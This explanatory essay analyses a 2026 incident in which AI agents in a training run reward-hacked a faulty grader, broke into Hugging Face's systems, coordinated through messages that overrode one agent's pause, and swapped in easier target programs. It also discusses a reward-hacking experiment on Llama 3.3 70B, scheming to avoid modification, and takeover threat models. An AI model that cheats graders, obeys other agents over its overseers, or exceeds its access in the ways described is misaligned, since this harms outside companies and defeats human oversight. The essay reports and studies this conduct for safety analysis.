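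*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes a first test with Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model. Researchers trained it on documents about a fictional AI that likes to get a score of 1 but stops caring about its score once it has a 1. They added 200 examples of this AI cheating because it did not yet have that score. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating.

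When the researchers gave the model new problems and told it that its score was already 1, it cheated about 10% of the time. Without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100% of the time. Another version was also trained without the examples, but its training prompt asked it to cheat without explaining how. That version cheated about 50% of the time in the final test.

A commenter on the forum version, *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations*, objected that cheating might have fallen because the model failed to generalise. It may have learned to cheat only when the prompt said it lacked its score, without having any desire to satisfy. The objection stands because the examples themselves linked cheating to lacking a score, although the difference between the prompts can't be the whole explanation, since it had no effect without the examples. The model also cheated on easy problems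 with correct tests, where honest code would have earned the full score. It had evidently not learned the intended preference, so the 10% is weak evidence that satiation works.

Satiation, which gives the agent a guaranteed score, depends more than the other remedies on identifying the motive correctly. It would not change the behavior of an agent acting purely out of habit. OpenAI notes that a schemer may want a grader's approval only to avoid modification or gain influence. A guaranteed score would not change that schemer's real goal, and the schemer might lose less by working badly on purpose.

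*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests telling these motives apart by changing whether the model believes that graders have power over its long-term goal. A model that wants approval for its own sake should respond to graders either way, while one that uses approval as a means to that goal should lose interest in graders it believes lack that power.

Accurate information might have been enough to make the Hugging Face agents leave the company alone. They already had answers that would have passed, so if OpenAI had described the grader truthfully and the agents had believed it, most would have had little reason to keep looking for clues about the grader. They would still have cheated, and OpenAI's test would still have been worthless.

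### Changing what agents learn from working together

OpenAI is building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. During the attack, one agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation to continue.

If agents were obeying one another's messages, teaching them to reject such messages should help. It would do less to stop agents that copy a method because they have seen it work, or that help without being asked. If team rewards taught agents to sacrifice their own runs, developers could score each agent separately. Training would then count what an agent lost by helping but not what its team gained, so it would discourage such sacrifices.

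But separate scores would also discourage useful help, and companies want agents that can divide up large jobs. A narrower change would be to reward cooperation only when agents share an assigned task and use the official tool. Neither change would reliably stop agents that cooperated because they shared a hidden goal, since they could accept a lower score to pursue it.

OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the effect of this training. GPT-6 Astra speculated about other agents far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the decrease to the training.

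### Was the attack halfway to a takeover?

In late August 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She was judging how far agents' behaviour had moved, not the probability of a takeover.

Cotra expects a takeover to begin inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, then draw in newer models and weaken its defences. Meanwhile the company, and eventually governments, would come to depend on the agents' work. Cotra thought that within six months agents would probably be able to set up the hidden operation.

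In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra based the concern largely on the agents' motives. Earlier cheating usually took minutes. In one of the most ambitious cases METR had seen, an agent accidentally crashed part of the service running its test, then spent a few hours trying to break into METR's systems to restore it. The Hugging Face agents took on projects that might have needed weeks. They also gained access and knowledge without a specific use in mind, and took risks for one another, which let the group achieve more than any agent could alone.

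Others think the agents' behavior can be explained without an unusual motive. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten compared OpenAI to someone who shuts a skilled lockpicker in a room full of practice locks and is then surprised to find the door open. Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, also thinks the goal was narrow, but finds it more concerning that the agents went to such lengths for it. OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide.

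The lockpicker comparison explains the escape better than the days of work that followed, but that work has an ordinary explanation too. The agents were trying to pass and were wrong about the grader. The critics are probably right that an ordinary goal was enough. The risk remains, though, because the conditions OpenAI lists are likely to occur together again. Companies want agents that persist and cooperate, and some tasks will always be broken. Stronger limits would help, but researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

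Cotra's concern is easier to defend than the 50% figure. Nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover, and the agents Cotra studied showed little sign of wanting to keep control of anything after their test. But an operation might last without any one agent planning that far ahead. Cotra reads OpenAI's report as showing that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found the earlier agents' messages and completed one of their unfinished projects, which was to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones. Each agent may have wanted only to pass its own test.
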